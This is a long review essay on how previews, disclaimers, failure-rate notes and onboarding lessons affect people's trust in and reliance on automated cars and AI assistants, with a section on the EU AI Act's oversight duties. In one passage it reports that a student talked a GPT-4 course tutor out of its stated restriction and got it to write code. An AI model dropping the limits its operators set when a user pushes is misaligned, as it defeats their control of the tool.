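Körber, Baseler and Bengler (2018) looked at what happens when an introduction changes drivers' trust just before an emergency. Their 40 participants took a 17-minute motorway drive in a simulated car with Level 3 automation, on the industry's scale from 0 to 5. At this level, the car drives and the driver may do something else, but has to take over when alerted. The introduction, made up of a video, a written description and a practice drive, promoted trust in the system for half the participants and lowered it for the other half.

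The introductions produced a medium-sized difference in reported trust. Participants whose introduction promoted trust spent less time looking at the road and instruments and more time on a side task. When they had to take over to avoid an obstacle, they took 1.154 seconds longer on average, in which time a car at 120 km/h covers about 38 metres. Their smallest time-to-collision, the time left before impact if the car had kept the same speed and course, was 0.933 seconds shorter on average.

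Six participants whose introduction to the automation promoted trust hit the obstacle, while none of those whose introduction lowered trust did. If the introductions had made no difference, a split this uneven would occur by chance only about once in 50 such experiments.

The drive also included two situations where taking over was optional, and there are conflicting accounts of what participants did in them. According to one, participants with promoted trust had 3.65 to 5 times the odds of overruling the automation. Realtime Technologies' *Human Factors Research*, an article from a simulator vendor, instead reports that participants with lowered trust took control 2.5 times more often. The vendor's version fits better with the gaze results. If it is right, participants with lowered trust also intervened more when they didn't need to, which would suggest that they were more cautious in general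 rather than better at judging when to intervene.

Such caution may be worthwhile in a car, but it makes Level 3 automation less useful, because the system's main attraction is that the driver can stop watching.

### The practice drive behind the difference

The groups differed in how they practised as well as in what they were told, so the collisions are weaker evidence that flattering descriptions are dangerous than they first appear. Souders, Agrawal and Peeta (2022), in *Impacts of In-vehicle Alert Systems on Situational Awareness and Driving Performance*, point out that participants with promoted trust practised taking over on a road with no obstacles, while those with lowered trust practised a critical take-over that resembled the later emergency. Either the lower trust or the practice may have helped the second group avoid a collision, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

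Souders and colleagues therefore gave everyone the same practice. Their 134 participants watched nearly identical videos about what a Level 3 system could and could not do. One version ended with a reminder to stay attentive and ready to take over, and the other with possible benefits of more advanced automation. Neither the participants nor the experimenter who dealt with them knew which version each participant had seen.

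Participants completed three simulated drives, each ending in an event that might require them to take over. The groups differed little in how they watched the road or took control. Only three collisions occurred, two of them among people who had seen the reminder.

The description in this experiment was only mildly flattering, so the result does not show that flattering descriptions are harmless. Both videos explained the system's limits, and the groups' ratings of trust did not differ significantly. One would not expect an introduction that leaves trust unchanged to have the same effects as one that changes it. The experiment does show that a few closing sentences make little difference once people have heard the limits and practised a take-over.

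Repeated use had a clearer effect than the videos. The share of time participants spent looking at the road fell by roughly a fifth from one drive to the next, with no significant difference between the groups. Participants had been told that their pay depended on both road safety and the number of side tasks they completed, so some of the decline may have been deliberate.

### Briefings and manuals in recent experiments

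A recent simulator experiment in Japan also found that experience affected trust more than a briefing did. Its 55 participants had never used Level 2 automation, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises constantly. Before driving, some heard only that they must monitor the road and respond to alerts. Others heard how the cameras detect the surroundings and why poor images cause problems. The rest heard mainly about the conditions in which the system might fail.

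Trust rose in all three groups, and the briefings made no significant difference to the increase. Among people briefed on the limits, average trust rose from about 52 to 72 out of 100.

After 15 minutes, the car ahead braked harder than the automation could, and an alert prompted drivers to take over. Drivers told how the system worked reacted in a median of 2.1 seconds, compared with 2.8 seconds for those told about its limits. Neither group differed reliably from drivers given only the basic instructions, whose median was 2.7 seconds.

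The researchers suggest that the briefing on limits, which mentioned rain and fog, may have led people to wait for signs of bad weather that never came. If so, a list of known weaknesses could narrow a driver's attention too much, just as practice with missed alarms left the Berlin operators vulnerable to false diagnoses. This is only a plausible guess, because the study had 15 to 20 people per group and a single emergency.

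Zhang and colleagues tested 36 middle-aged and older drivers on real roads. Twelve had studied owners' manuals, twelve had read an illustrated summary that emphasised the limits of adaptive cruise control and lane keeping, and twelve had practised eight difficult situations in a simulator. Within a week of this preparation, they all drove a car with both features for 30 to 40 minutes, mostly on motorways, with an experimenter on board to help.

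All three kinds of training improved knowledge. Immediately after training, readers of the summary scored about 18 percentage points higher on multiple-choice questions than readers of the manuals, adjusting for starting scores, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after the drive. Readers of the summary also switched on lane keeping 1.40 times as often as readers of the manuals, and cruise control 1.45 times as often.

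Zhang and colleagues describe this as safer engagement, but the data do not establish that it was safer. Someone who activates a feature more often may be using it more, or may be sensibly turning it off at junctions and then on again. The drive included no staged failure, so the experiment could not test whether the summary helped drivers reject the automation when it was wrong. The experiment shows that a short, clear description can increase use, which might reduce disuse, but it does not show how the description affects misuse.

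### Recognising when to take over

A driver can know that lane keeping fails on faded markings and still not notice that the markings have faded. In *Should I take over?*, Boelhouwer, van den Beukel and colleagues tested whether knowledge of a partially automated car helps drivers decide when to take over. According to Souders and colleagues' summary, printed information similar to a user's manual did not make drivers better at recognising when they needed to resume control.

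The evidence is mixed on whether descriptions help people recognise a failure or only change their behaviour. The printed information in Boelhouwer and colleagues' experiment did not meaningfully change drivers' mental models either, so the drivers may never have absorbed it. Körber, Baseler and Bengler did change behaviour, but their car signalled when to take over, so they measured how people responded to an alarm rather than whether they could have managed without one. The correctly informed drivers in Chemnitz apparently did recognise risky situations, at least well enough to put down a side task.

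The difference may come from how closely the description matches what the driver later sees. The Chemnitz drivers drove a fixed route and met the problems they had read about, whereas most of the many situations a manual covers will not arise on the next trip.

Instruction during the drive can make that connection for the driver. In a three-session simulator experiment, researchers asked people to use automation only when they thought it was safe. Some had read a brochure beforehand, while others had a digital tutor in the car during the first session. The tutor reduced inappropriate reliance in all three sessions, including the two after it was removed. By the last session, however, the tutored drivers also showed some undertrust, so part of the improvement may have come from using the automation less.

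### Months of driving

Notable situations occur more often in simulator studies than in real driving. Körber, Baseler and Bengler fitted three into 17 minutes, while a commuter might go for months without one. People in a simulator also know that someone is watching and that a collision will not hurt them, and the experimenter usually chooses the distraction. These conditions are suitable for comparing introductions, but they provide little evidence of how often drivers will look away in everyday driving after several months with the car.

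The on-road study in Germany comes closer, but it included only ten drives over two months, all on one familiar route. If trust settled after 3.5 hours, the study covered only about 3.5 hours of use after that. An owner who commutes for an hour a day exceeds the study's total of roughly seven hours in about a week, and has far more time to forget the parts of the manual that experience has not confirmed.

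This research also includes few experienced users. *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (2015) notes that many studies of the technology had recruited only people who had never used it. The gap remains, and *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, which examines repeated use, still lists the lasting effects of a system failure on trust and monitoring as an open question.

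## Notices about an assistant's abilities and limits before first use

Most people who start using a chatbot or an email assistant see, at best, one screen about what the product can do and where it may go wrong. *Show capabilities and limitations*, by the design studio IF, recommends such a screen, written in short, authoritative statements, with reminders later when the user reaches one of the limits. IF lists calibrated trust as the first advantage but offers no experiment to support this.

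### An email assistant that was right half the time

Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, tested three notices for an assistant that finds meeting requests in email. They built a copy of an Outlook inbox in which the assistant highlighted any sentence that seemed to propose a meeting. Clicking the highlight opened a calendar shortcut. In pretests, people expected the assistant to be right about 75% of the time, so the researchers set its accuracy at 50% so that it would disappoint most people.

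The accuracy indicator was a half-filled gauge with the figure 50% and an explanatory sentence. The example-based explanation said that the assistant looks for phrases about meetings in each sentence, and showed its verdicts on four sample sentences. One verdict was arguably a mistake, because the assistant did not treat "Can we discuss in the morning?" as a request. The control slider let users choose between fewer detections, which risked missing requests, and more detections, which risked false ones.

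Of the 150 people in the first study, 116 passed an attention check. Participants tried the assistant on four emails, estimated its accuracy, saw one or more of the notices and then estimated again. The accuracy indicator stated the correct figure, but people who saw it lowered their average estimate only from about 77% to 68%, a third of the way to that figure.

The remaining participants saw the explanation, with or without the slider, and their average estimate rose from about 74% to 79%. Kocielnik and colleagues did not test this rise, and it may be noise. But it resembles the result with the camouflage detector, where students who learned why the aid might err trusted it more. People who saw the explanation also rated their own understanding higher (5.90 out of 7, compared with 5.44), but nobody checked whether they could predict which emails the assistant would get wrong.

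For the second study, the researchers recruited another 400 people, kept the 325 who passed the checks, and asked them to deal with 20 emails. Both versions of the assistant were right about ten of them. One missed eight meeting requests and wrongly highlighted two emails, while the other missed two requests and wrongly highlighted eight.

The two versions of the assistant were equally accurate, but people who used the one that missed more requests estimated its accuracy at 58%, while those who used the other estimated 71%. They were also less willing to accept the version that missed more. Kocielnik and colleagues had predicted the opposite. They suggest that users can easily ignore a false highlight but have to schedule a missed request by hand. Their counts also imply that the inbox with more missed requests contained 13 genuine requests and the other only 7, so people using the first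 may simply have had more work to do.

The notices made a difference only with the version that missed more requests. Among people who used that version, average acceptance was 5.23 out of 7 for those who had seen a single notice and 4.56 for those who had seen none, and average satisfaction was 4.43 compared with 3.86. This fits the experiment's underlying theory that satisfaction depends on the gap between what users expect and what they get. The other version roughly met people's expectations, so there was little disappointment for a notice to reduce.

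The slider had the clearest effect. Acceptance fell during the task by 0.17 points among people who saw the slider and by 0.81 among people who saw no notice. But the researchers had already assigned each participant to one of the two versions, so moving the slider apparently did not change the highlights. If so, people were more willing to accept the assistant because they felt they had adjusted it.

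### Acceptance and correct reliance

The acceptance score averaged five ratings: whether people would use the assistant, would recommend it, and found it helpful, good for their productivity, or annoying. This is worth measuring if a company fears that customers will abandon a useful but imperfect product. But the score doesn't measure overreliance, because someone can like an assistant and recommend it while overlooking the meeting requests it misses.

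The second study's closest measure of correct reliance was how accurately people handled the 20 emails, which did not differ significantly between people with and without a notice. The researchers reported only this overall score, although the software recorded what participants did with each email. They could have counted how often people overlooked a request that the assistant had missed, or scheduled a meeting because of a false highlight.

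The accuracy indicator could not have helped users much in telling the assistant's correct results from its mistakes. Both versions were 50% accurate, but they called for different strategies. In the version that missed more requests, 5 of the 7 highlights were right, but 8 of the 13 emails without a highlight contained a request, so it made sense to trust the highlights and read everything else carefully. In the other version, only 5 of the 13 highlights were right, while 5 of the 7 emails without one contained no request, so it made sense to be suspicious of the highlights. For the first version, a sentence such as "This assistant misses many requests, so read the emails it has not highlighted" would have been more useful.

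### A tutor that gave poor advice

Bo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, compared notices before use with warnings inside the answers. In a database course at a Canadian university, 199 students completed an assignment for bonus marks and could consult a tutor built on the language model GPT-4. Just before receiving the link to the tutor, some students read its system prompt, the full instructions its developers had given it. Others read a short summary of the tutor's goals and restrictions, and the rest read an unrelated text. All of them had to stay on the page for at least 20 seconds. Separately, the researchers had the tutor end its replies to some students with a reminder to verify the information.

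Students answered a difficult question on their own and then revised their answer with the tutor's help. The revisions lowered their scores by an average of 0.10 out of 1, while their confidence in their answers rose by 0.94 points on a seven-point scale. Reading about the tutor beforehand did not significantly affect students' scores or how many changes they made to their answers, but confidence rose less among students who had read the system prompt than among those who had read the unrelated text.

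Students also expected more of the tutor after a disclosure. Their ratings of how helpful it would be rose by 0.36 points, compared with 0.03 after the unrelated text. Once students had used the tutor, the ratings fell by 1.28 points for those given a disclosure and 0.83 for those given the unrelated text. Bo, Kumar and colleagues conclude that the disclosures may have raised students' expectations too high.

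This is not very surprising, because the summary did not mention how often the tutor was wrong. The summary described what the tutor would offer, namely hints, clarifications and good learning strategies, and what it would refuse to do, such as writing code. In Lee and See's terms, students learned about the tutor's purpose and probably inferred its performance. Many said afterwards that they would have liked information about performance, such as accuracy statistics or a list of the course material the tutor covered.

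The system prompt changed how students used the tutor. Those who had read it were more likely to paraphrase the assignment question in their first message instead of pasting it in. At least one also took the stated restrictions as a challenge and got the tutor to write code. There is no sign that this preview helped students judge the tutor's answers.

### Warnings placed beside the answers

The reminders in the tutor's replies may have done more. Scores fell by 0.05 among students who received them and by 0.14 among students who did not. If the reminders had no effect, a difference this large would occur in about 6 experiments out of 100, so the evidence is only suggestive. Students who received reminders also wrote slightly longer messages, averaging 26 words instead of 22.

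Because much of the tutor's advice on this question was poor, anything that made students stick to their own answers would probably have protected their scores. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the reminders improved students' judgement or only made them more cautious.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) could separate the two because it mixed good advice with bad. Its 400 participants answered two hard reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They answered each question alone, received advice from the language model GPT-4o, and answered again. One group saw a reminder to verify the advice at the end of each piece. The table covers cases where the advice differed from the participant's first answer. On the jar questions, participants count as following the advice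 if they moved their estimate more than halfway towards it.

| Task | Helpful advice followed | Bad advice followed | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSAT, no reminder | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| LSAT, reminder | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| Jars, no reminder | 80% | 61% | 19 points |
| Jars, reminder | 74% | 53% | 21 points |

On the LSAT questions, the reminder seems to have helped people tell good advice from bad, since they followed bad advice less often but good advice no less often. On the jar questions, they followed both somewhat less often, which looks more like general caution.

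The LSAT result is encouraging but fragile. Bo, Wan and Anderson tested three interventions and used three definitions of following advice on the jar questions, giving twelve comparisons on their overall measure of appropriate reliance. Only the LSAT result was statistically significant (p = 0.04), and the reminder did not significantly improve people's final LSAT answers. Participants also saw the reminder only four times, which is probably too few for them to start ignoring it. The researchers expect the effect might fade with longer use.

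A more familiar warning had no detectable effect on medical students. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 students three cases, each written to fit two diagnoses. After choosing one diagnosis, students received feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, in favour of the other. Some also saw a prominent warning: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Students who saw the warning changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for those who did not.

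The researchers suggest that the students already gave ChatGPT so little weight that a warning could hardly reduce it further. That is plausible, but it means the experiment was a poor test of whether the warning helps people who rely on ChatGPT too much. The result is also imprecise, as it is compatible with the warning halving the odds of a change or more than doubling them. Because both diagnoses fitted each case, a student who changed to ChatGPT's answer was not necessarily making a mistake, so the experiment could measure reliance but not overreliance.

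More specific wording might work better. Respondents to the survey in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) disliked vague statements that AI can make mistakes, which most of them already knew, and preferred direct encouragement to check the results. These preferences don't show which warnings people act on.

People may also be poor judges of how warnings affect them. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, asked 52 people to rate short advisory texts and say how much the disclaimer had influenced their opinion. The average reported influence was between 3.23 and 3.40 out of 5 for texts with a disclaimer, depending on its position, and 3.12 for texts without one. Some respondents took disclaimers as a sign of honesty, which would make the disclaimers counterproductive, but the study is too small to show how common this reaction is.

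### What the EU AI Act requires

European lawmakers have made advance information a legal duty for high-risk AI systems, which include many used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. An email assistant that looks for meeting requests would almost certainly not count as high-risk.

Article 13, as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to come with instructions for use that are concise, complete, correct and clear. The instructions must state the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect accuracy. They must also cover foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights and, when appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups of people.

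In theory, the information Article 13 requires is a better preview than any of the notices in these experiments. The email assistant's gauge gave a single accuracy figure, but a provider who followed Article 13 closely would probably report missed requests and false highlights separately and describe the kinds of email that cause them.

Article 14, in the Commission's text, concerns the people assigned to oversee the system. The provider must supply the system in a way that enables them, as appropriate and proportionate, to understand its capacities and limitations, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and override that output or stop the system. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency towards overreliance.

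Neither article applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed both. According to the National Law Review, the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for systems embedded in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

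### From information to oversight

The two articles are based on the assumption that people can oversee a system better when they have the right information in advance. The experiments partly support this. People adjusted their expectations when they saw an accuracy figure, but not by enough. In Chemnitz, drivers who had read an accurate description of cruise control paid more attention in situations the system might not handle. Article 13 requires providers to describe circumstances of this kind, and researchers have tested similar statements of limits in an app for skin lesions.

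Article 13's instructions are for deployers, the organisations that use a system, so they may not reach the person who needs them. A company's legal department could receive excellent instructions that its recruiters never read. Article 14 concerns the individual overseer and requires that people can oversee the system effectively, but it sets no measure of whether they do, such as the share of wrong outputs they reject.

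The requirement to make overseers aware of automation bias has the least support. Someone who knows that people rely too much on machines has a reason to be careful but still doesn't know which outputs to doubt. The database students were wary before the assignment, rating their trust in chatbots' answers at 3.15 out of 7, yet their scores fell when they used the tutor.

Much longer preparation does not seem to solve the problem either. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. Those given ChatGPT advice with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those given error-free advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped, and part of the difference may reflect the benefit of good advice rather than the harm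 of bad advice. Even so, the result suggests that trained professionals did not catch all the errors.

Experience can make up for a poor preview, but only if people find out when the system was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with AI assistants that had different records of accuracy. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, assistants with a record of good advice persuaded them 67% of the time and those with a record of bad advice 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%.

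A driver usually notices when cruise control fails to slow for a stopped car, but a recruiter who accepts an AI system's recommendation to reject a good applicant will probably never find out. The recruiter therefore has less chance to correct a mistaken impression of the system. Advance information matters more for overseers like this than it did for the drivers, but they also have less opportunity to learn how to apply it.

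Information is only one influence on how carefully people check. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, argues that the awareness requirement is hard to enforce and that the Act, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address how design and context cause automation bias. The Berlin operators, for instance, had to check their aid while doing two other tasks. In an office, the deployer decides how many cases an overseer must handle in an hour, and the provider's instructions cannot give the overseer more time to check each case.

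## Lessons on where an AI fails, before the work or beside each case

An overseer who has a minute for each case needs to know which cases need more time. A known pattern of failure, such as a program's tendency to confuse two kinds of woodpecker, might show this, but an overall accuracy figure cannot.

Researchers have tried teaching people the patterns in an AI's failures before the work starts, and putting a note beside each affected case. After a lesson, people have to remember the pattern and recognise a case that fits it. With a note, they don't have to do either, but software must be able to recognise the case.

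### Rules that learners wrote for themselves

Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, looked for the few examples that would teach a person most about an AI. They assumed that someone facing a new case recalls similar cases from training and does what would have worked there, or falls back on habit if nothing similar comes to mind. On this assumption, one good example can correct decisions across a neighbourhood of similar cases. Their software finds the example and neighbourhood that would remove the most errors, adds them to the lessons and searches again.

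The learner either answers each example or hands it to the AI, then sees the correct answer, the AI's answer and which choice would have been better. The learner then sees two contrasting examples and a list of words typical of the neighbourhood, and finally writes a rule about when to use the AI.

The researchers recruited 150 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to answer questions about passages from Wikipedia. They simulated an AI that was always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the others, so a correct rule would be that the AI was good, or bad, at a particular topic. Fifty people worked through nine examples selected by the new method, 50 had lessons from a rival method, and 50 had no lessons. The AI was right on seven of the 15 test questions.

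Average scores were almost equal, at 58.2 out of 100 with the new lessons and 57.6 with none. Taught participants did better on the questions they answered themselves (67.6 compared with 57.6) but worse on those they handed over to the AI (50.7 compared with 57.8). A rough calculation from these figures suggests that taught participants handed over about 60% of the questions the AI would get right and 51% of those it would get wrong, compared with about 61% and 39% for untaught participants.

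The lessons therefore did not reduce overreliance, but the comparison favoured the untaught participants. They could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it, which gave them a chance to spot mistakes, while taught participants had to decide from what they had learned.

Only 25 of the 50 people who had the new lessons wrote accurate rules. Some of the others wrote rules that were too general, such as that the AI was good at "people" when it was good at musicians, and 11 wrote something irrelevant. Participants with accurate rules scored 62.8 and the rest scored 53.5, but careful people may have been better at both writing rules and answering questions.

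Participants who had written accurate rules often failed to apply them, even though they could reread them on the screen throughout the test. For the nine topics in the lessons, an accurate rule identified exactly which questions to hand over. Yet these participants scored only 53.4 on the questions they handed over, when handing over questions at random would have scored about 47.

### Letting software find and describe the patterns

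Because half the learners had drawn the wrong lesson, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues had software write the rules instead in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023). In the main task, participants looked at a blurred photograph taken from a car and decided whether it contained a traffic light.

The method starts with data on where people make mistakes and when they choose to use the AI's answer. In the traffic-light task, this data came from 25 participants who judged photographs without the AI and then with it. The researchers used 400 of these judgements to estimate what people would do with the rest of the photographs. They could then work out the better choice for each one, which was to use the AI if the person would be wrong and the AI right, and otherwise to ignore it.

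Next, software looks for regions, which are groups of similar photographs where people should change what they do. A model called CLIP turns each photograph into a list of numbers, which works like a position on a map, with similar scenes close together. A region is everything within a certain distance of a central point. The software tries different centres and distances, and for each region it calculates

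gain = errors under people's present habits − errors if they followed one instruction throughout the region.

The instruction is either "use the AI" or "ignore the AI". Suppose people make 30 errors on 100 photographs of motorways at night, and would make 22 if they always used the AI, so the gain is 8 errors. The software keeps the region with the largest gain, as long as the region is neither too small nor too large and the same instruction suits most of its photographs. It then searches for another region, counting only errors that the earlier instructions would not have prevented.

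The method teaches people where they misjudge when to use the AI, rather than listing its weaknesses, so it can address disuse as well as misuse. If the AI does badly in fog but people already ignore it there, they need no lesson about it. If it does well at night and people ignore it, the software creates a lesson telling them to use it.

To describe a region, the software gives a language model captions for 15 photographs inside the region and five outside, and asks for a summary that distinguishes the two groups. It then finds the outside photograph that fits the summary best and the inside photograph that fits it worst, adds both to the lists, and asks again. In one example, the first summary described motorways at night in various weather. After the software found a photograph outside the region of a busy city street that closely fitted this summary, the language model added that the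 motorways were uncongested.

Each lesson covers one region. The learner judges a photograph with the AI's prediction in view, finds out whether they and the AI were right, and then reads the general rule, which consists of a description of the region, the instruction, and how accurate people and the AI are there. A gallery shows more photographs from the region. At the end, the learner repeats the lessons whose examples they got wrong.

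### The traffic-light experiment

Before any lessons, participants practised alone and read a "human-AI card". The card listed average accuracy as 78% for the AI and 72% for people. It also listed the AI's accuracy on different types of photograph, including 90% on those with more than five traffic lights, 62% on those with one to four, and 86% on those with none.

The 62% is a useful warning, but participants could not apply it directly because it depended on whether the photograph contained a traffic light, which was what they had to decide. A warning to take more care when the AI reported no light would have been easier to use, and participants could have worked it out from the card. About half the photographs contained a light, so the card's figures imply that the AI was right about five times in six when it reported a light and about three times in four when it reported none.

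Everyone who worked with the AI saw the card, so the experiment tested what lessons added to it. Some participants also received recommendations during the work. Whenever a case fell into a known region, they saw the region's description and advice to use or ignore the AI. Each traffic-light group had 50 people, who each judged 20 photographs. The table also includes a second task, with exam questions.

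| Condition | Traffic lights: accuracy | Traffic lights: used AI's answer | Exam questions: accuracy | Exam questions: used AI's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI alone | 79.0% | – | 72.9% | – |
| Person alone | 78.5% | – | 52.8% | – |
| Person with AI and card | 77.2% | 16.5% | 75.0% | 40.0% |
| With lessons added | 82.6% | 25.5% | 74.4% | 40.6% |
| With recommendations added | 81.4% | 21.4% | 69.8% | 34.2% |
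| With lessons and recommendations added | 79.9% | 66.5% | 73.7% | 34.5% |
| With lessons from a rival method added | 80.4% | 24.4% | – | – |

Lessons raised accuracy on the traffic lights by 5.4 percentage points, the only statistically significant improvement (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple comparisons). People who had the lessons also did better than either the AI or unaided people, and spent less time on each photograph (5.9 seconds compared with 7.8).

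The evidence that the lessons beat the alternatives is weaker. Recommendations alone raised accuracy by 4.2 points, a gain that was not significant but was only 1.2 points smaller than the gain from lessons. With groups of this size, that difference could easily be due to chance, and so could the 2.2-point difference between the new lessons and those from the rival method, which had examples and feedback but no general rules. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from practice, including practice at spotting traffic lights in blurred photographs.

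The rules are another reason for doubt. One region was described as "various scenes of city streets and highways with varying weather conditions, traffic, and signage", which would fit most photographs taken from a car. When Mozannar and colleagues planted known regions in simulated traffic-light data, their software recovered them poorly, scoring 0.02 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The real regions may have been better, but it is hard to see how anyone could have used such a description to decide when to trust the AI.

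The results also do not show whether overreliance fell, because the percentages in the table do not separate right AI answers from wrong ones. They are not acceptance rates either, because the researchers told participants to press the "Use AI Answer" button only if the AI had helped them. Participants pressed the button more often after the lessons, which suggests that part of the improvement came from less disuse.

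The group with both lessons and recommendations pressed it on 66.5% of photographs and was about as accurate as the AI. This may be because constant advice led these participants to defer to the AI when they would have done better alone.

### No gain on exam questions

In the second task, participants answered multiple-choice exam questions from a large set called MMLU, with help from GPT-3.5, the language model then behind ChatGPT. They saw its answer and a one-sentence explanation. The researchers picked 14 subjects, including five where GPT-3.5 did much better than its average and five where it did much worse. Participants in the lesson groups learned about seven regions.

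The lessons had no effect on accuracy, which was 74.4%, compared with 75.0% for people who had only the card. Recommendations alone may have done harm, since accuracy was 5.2 points lower, though not significantly so after correction (p = 0.10), and each question took about six seconds longer.

Mozannar and colleagues offer two likely reasons for the null result. GPT-3.5 was about 20 points more accurate than unaided people, so overruling it seldom helped. Its explanations also often included signs of doubt, such as a statement that the question lacked information, which gave everyone a clue that the particular answer might be wrong.

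The null result still casts some doubt on the idea that clear rules are what people need. Many of the exam regions had simple descriptions that anyone could recognise, such as questions about sociology or anatomy. There was no gain with these clear descriptions, although there was one with the vague traffic-light descriptions.

*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025), from the University of Utah, examines why teaching people about language models' errors has worked less well than hoped. It grouped the items in two datasets by their existing labels and found sizeable, error-prone groups, so there are patterns to teach. In its user study, teaching these patterns helped people anticipate when the model was likely to be wrong, but did not make people and AI more accurate together.

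This result is plausible for difficult questions. In a yes-or-no task, such as the earlier example of 100 cases, rejecting a wrong answer gives the right one. On a question with four options, someone who correctly suspects the AI is wrong still has three left to choose from, and may know less about the subject than the AI. The lesson has then improved their mental model of the AI without helping them find the right answer.

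### Failure rates beside the affected cases

In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) put each failure rate next to the cases it applied to. People received these notes during the work, so the notes are not previews, but they contain much the same information as a lesson.

The researchers recruited 225 people for three tasks: judging whether hotel reviews were genuine, classifying satellite images, and identifying birds. In each task, some participants worked alone, some saw an AI's answers, and some saw the answers together with the notes. After exclusions, 209 people remained, or 20 to 25 in each group.

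Each participant labelled 30 items. The simulated AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, but on two of five from one problem group and one of five from another. The problem groups were easy to define: for reviews, very short texts and texts with more than three exclamation marks; for birds, two similar kinds of wren and two similar kinds of woodpecker. A typical note said that the model was 20% accurate for that type of item, or that it confused those two classes 80% of the time.

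People who had the AI and the notes were more accurate than people working alone, by about 14 percentage points on reviews and 8 on birds. There was no significant difference on satellite images, probably because people working alone were already right about 90% of the time. The notes did not significantly improve overall accuracy in any task compared with seeing the AI's answers without them. The experiment is therefore better evidence for giving people the AI and the notes together than for adding notes to the AI's answers.

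For the woodpeckers, people who saw only the AI's answers did worse than people working alone, and the notes removed this disadvantage. People could tell the two birds apart, but the AI misled them. The notes reduced overreliance by stopping people from following it, though hiding the AI's answers would apparently have worked about as well.

The notes made no significant difference on the problem reviews. This is surprising because a review has only two possible verdicts, so if an AI is right 20% of the time, the opposite verdict is right 80% of the time. Participants either did not make this inference or did not trust it. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that the notes did not make it clear enough what to do. A note such as "The opposite answer is usually right for reviews like this" might have worked better.

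Much of the gain over unaided work came from the ordinary items, which had no notes. On ordinary reviews, people with the AI and the notes beat unaided people by about 20 points, while people with only the AI beat them by about 14. Cabrera and colleagues' explanation is that people who can attribute the AI's errors to a few recognisable groups rely on it more everywhere else. This resembles what Lee and See call functional specificity, and it means a warning about failures can reduce disuse. But the evidence is tentative, because accuracy on ordinary birds did not differ significantly between people with the notes and people with only the AI.

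Greater reliance was safe here because the experimenters had marked every problem group, and the AI was right 95% of the time on unmarked items. A real developer will not have found every weakness, so users who take a missing note as a sign of safety could become more vulnerable to undiscovered failures.

### A stated accuracy of 90%

The researchers told everyone who used the AI that it was 90% accurate, but it was right on 22 of the 30 items, or 73%. They wanted an AI that seemed worth using but failed often enough to study in a short session. They argue that the discrepancy should not affect the comparison because both AI groups heard the same figure.

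That is only partly convincing, because both groups received a misleading preview but only one received notes that corrected it for the worst items. The experiment therefore shows how notes on failure rates affect people who have heard an inflated claim. If both groups had been given the true figure of 73%, participants without notes might have checked more, and the notes might have made less difference.

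The notes did not significantly change how much people said they trusted the AI, how helpful they found it, or whether they wanted to use it again. Cabrera and colleagues had expected all three ratings to rise. The groups were small, so the study could have missed a modest change. But the woodpecker result shows that people can change how they use an AI's answers without a measurable change in their trust.

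### Intervening when trust is very high or very low

Someone has to find a failure pattern before a note can describe it. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, instead timed their help according to how much the user trusted the AI. Participants worked through 30 problems. For each one, they chose an answer, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, made a final choice, learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Laypeople answered science questions, and doctors made diagnoses from lists of symptoms.

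Doctors with high trust accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% when it was higher. The AI's reliability did not change during a session, so a recent run of good or bad answers did not help predict whether the next one would be right.

When trust was above 8, the AI gave reasons why its answer might be wrong. This reduced overreliance at those moments by 10% to 23%, depending on the task, and total inappropriate reliance (the sum of the overreliance and underreliance rates) by 19% to 36%. When trust was below 5, the AI gave reasons in favour of its answer, which reduced underreliance by 13% to 31%. Showing either kind of explanation every time generally helped less, and always showing supporting explanations made the doctors' decisions less accurate.

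A further experiment, with 30 people in each group, used science questions and a real language model instead of the simulated AI. When trust was high, overreliance was 56.4% without added reasons for doubt and 42.4% with them. When trust was low, underreliance was 65.1% without supporting reasons and 44.4% with them.

These figures cover only moments of high or low trust, and an explanation can affect how often such moments occur later, so the groups may not have been entirely comparable. The method also requires a measure of how much the user trusts the AI. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer this from the history of each session, but their estimates identified high or low trust poorly. In ordinary work, few people will want to rate their trust after every answer, and in many jobs they will not learn the correct answer either.

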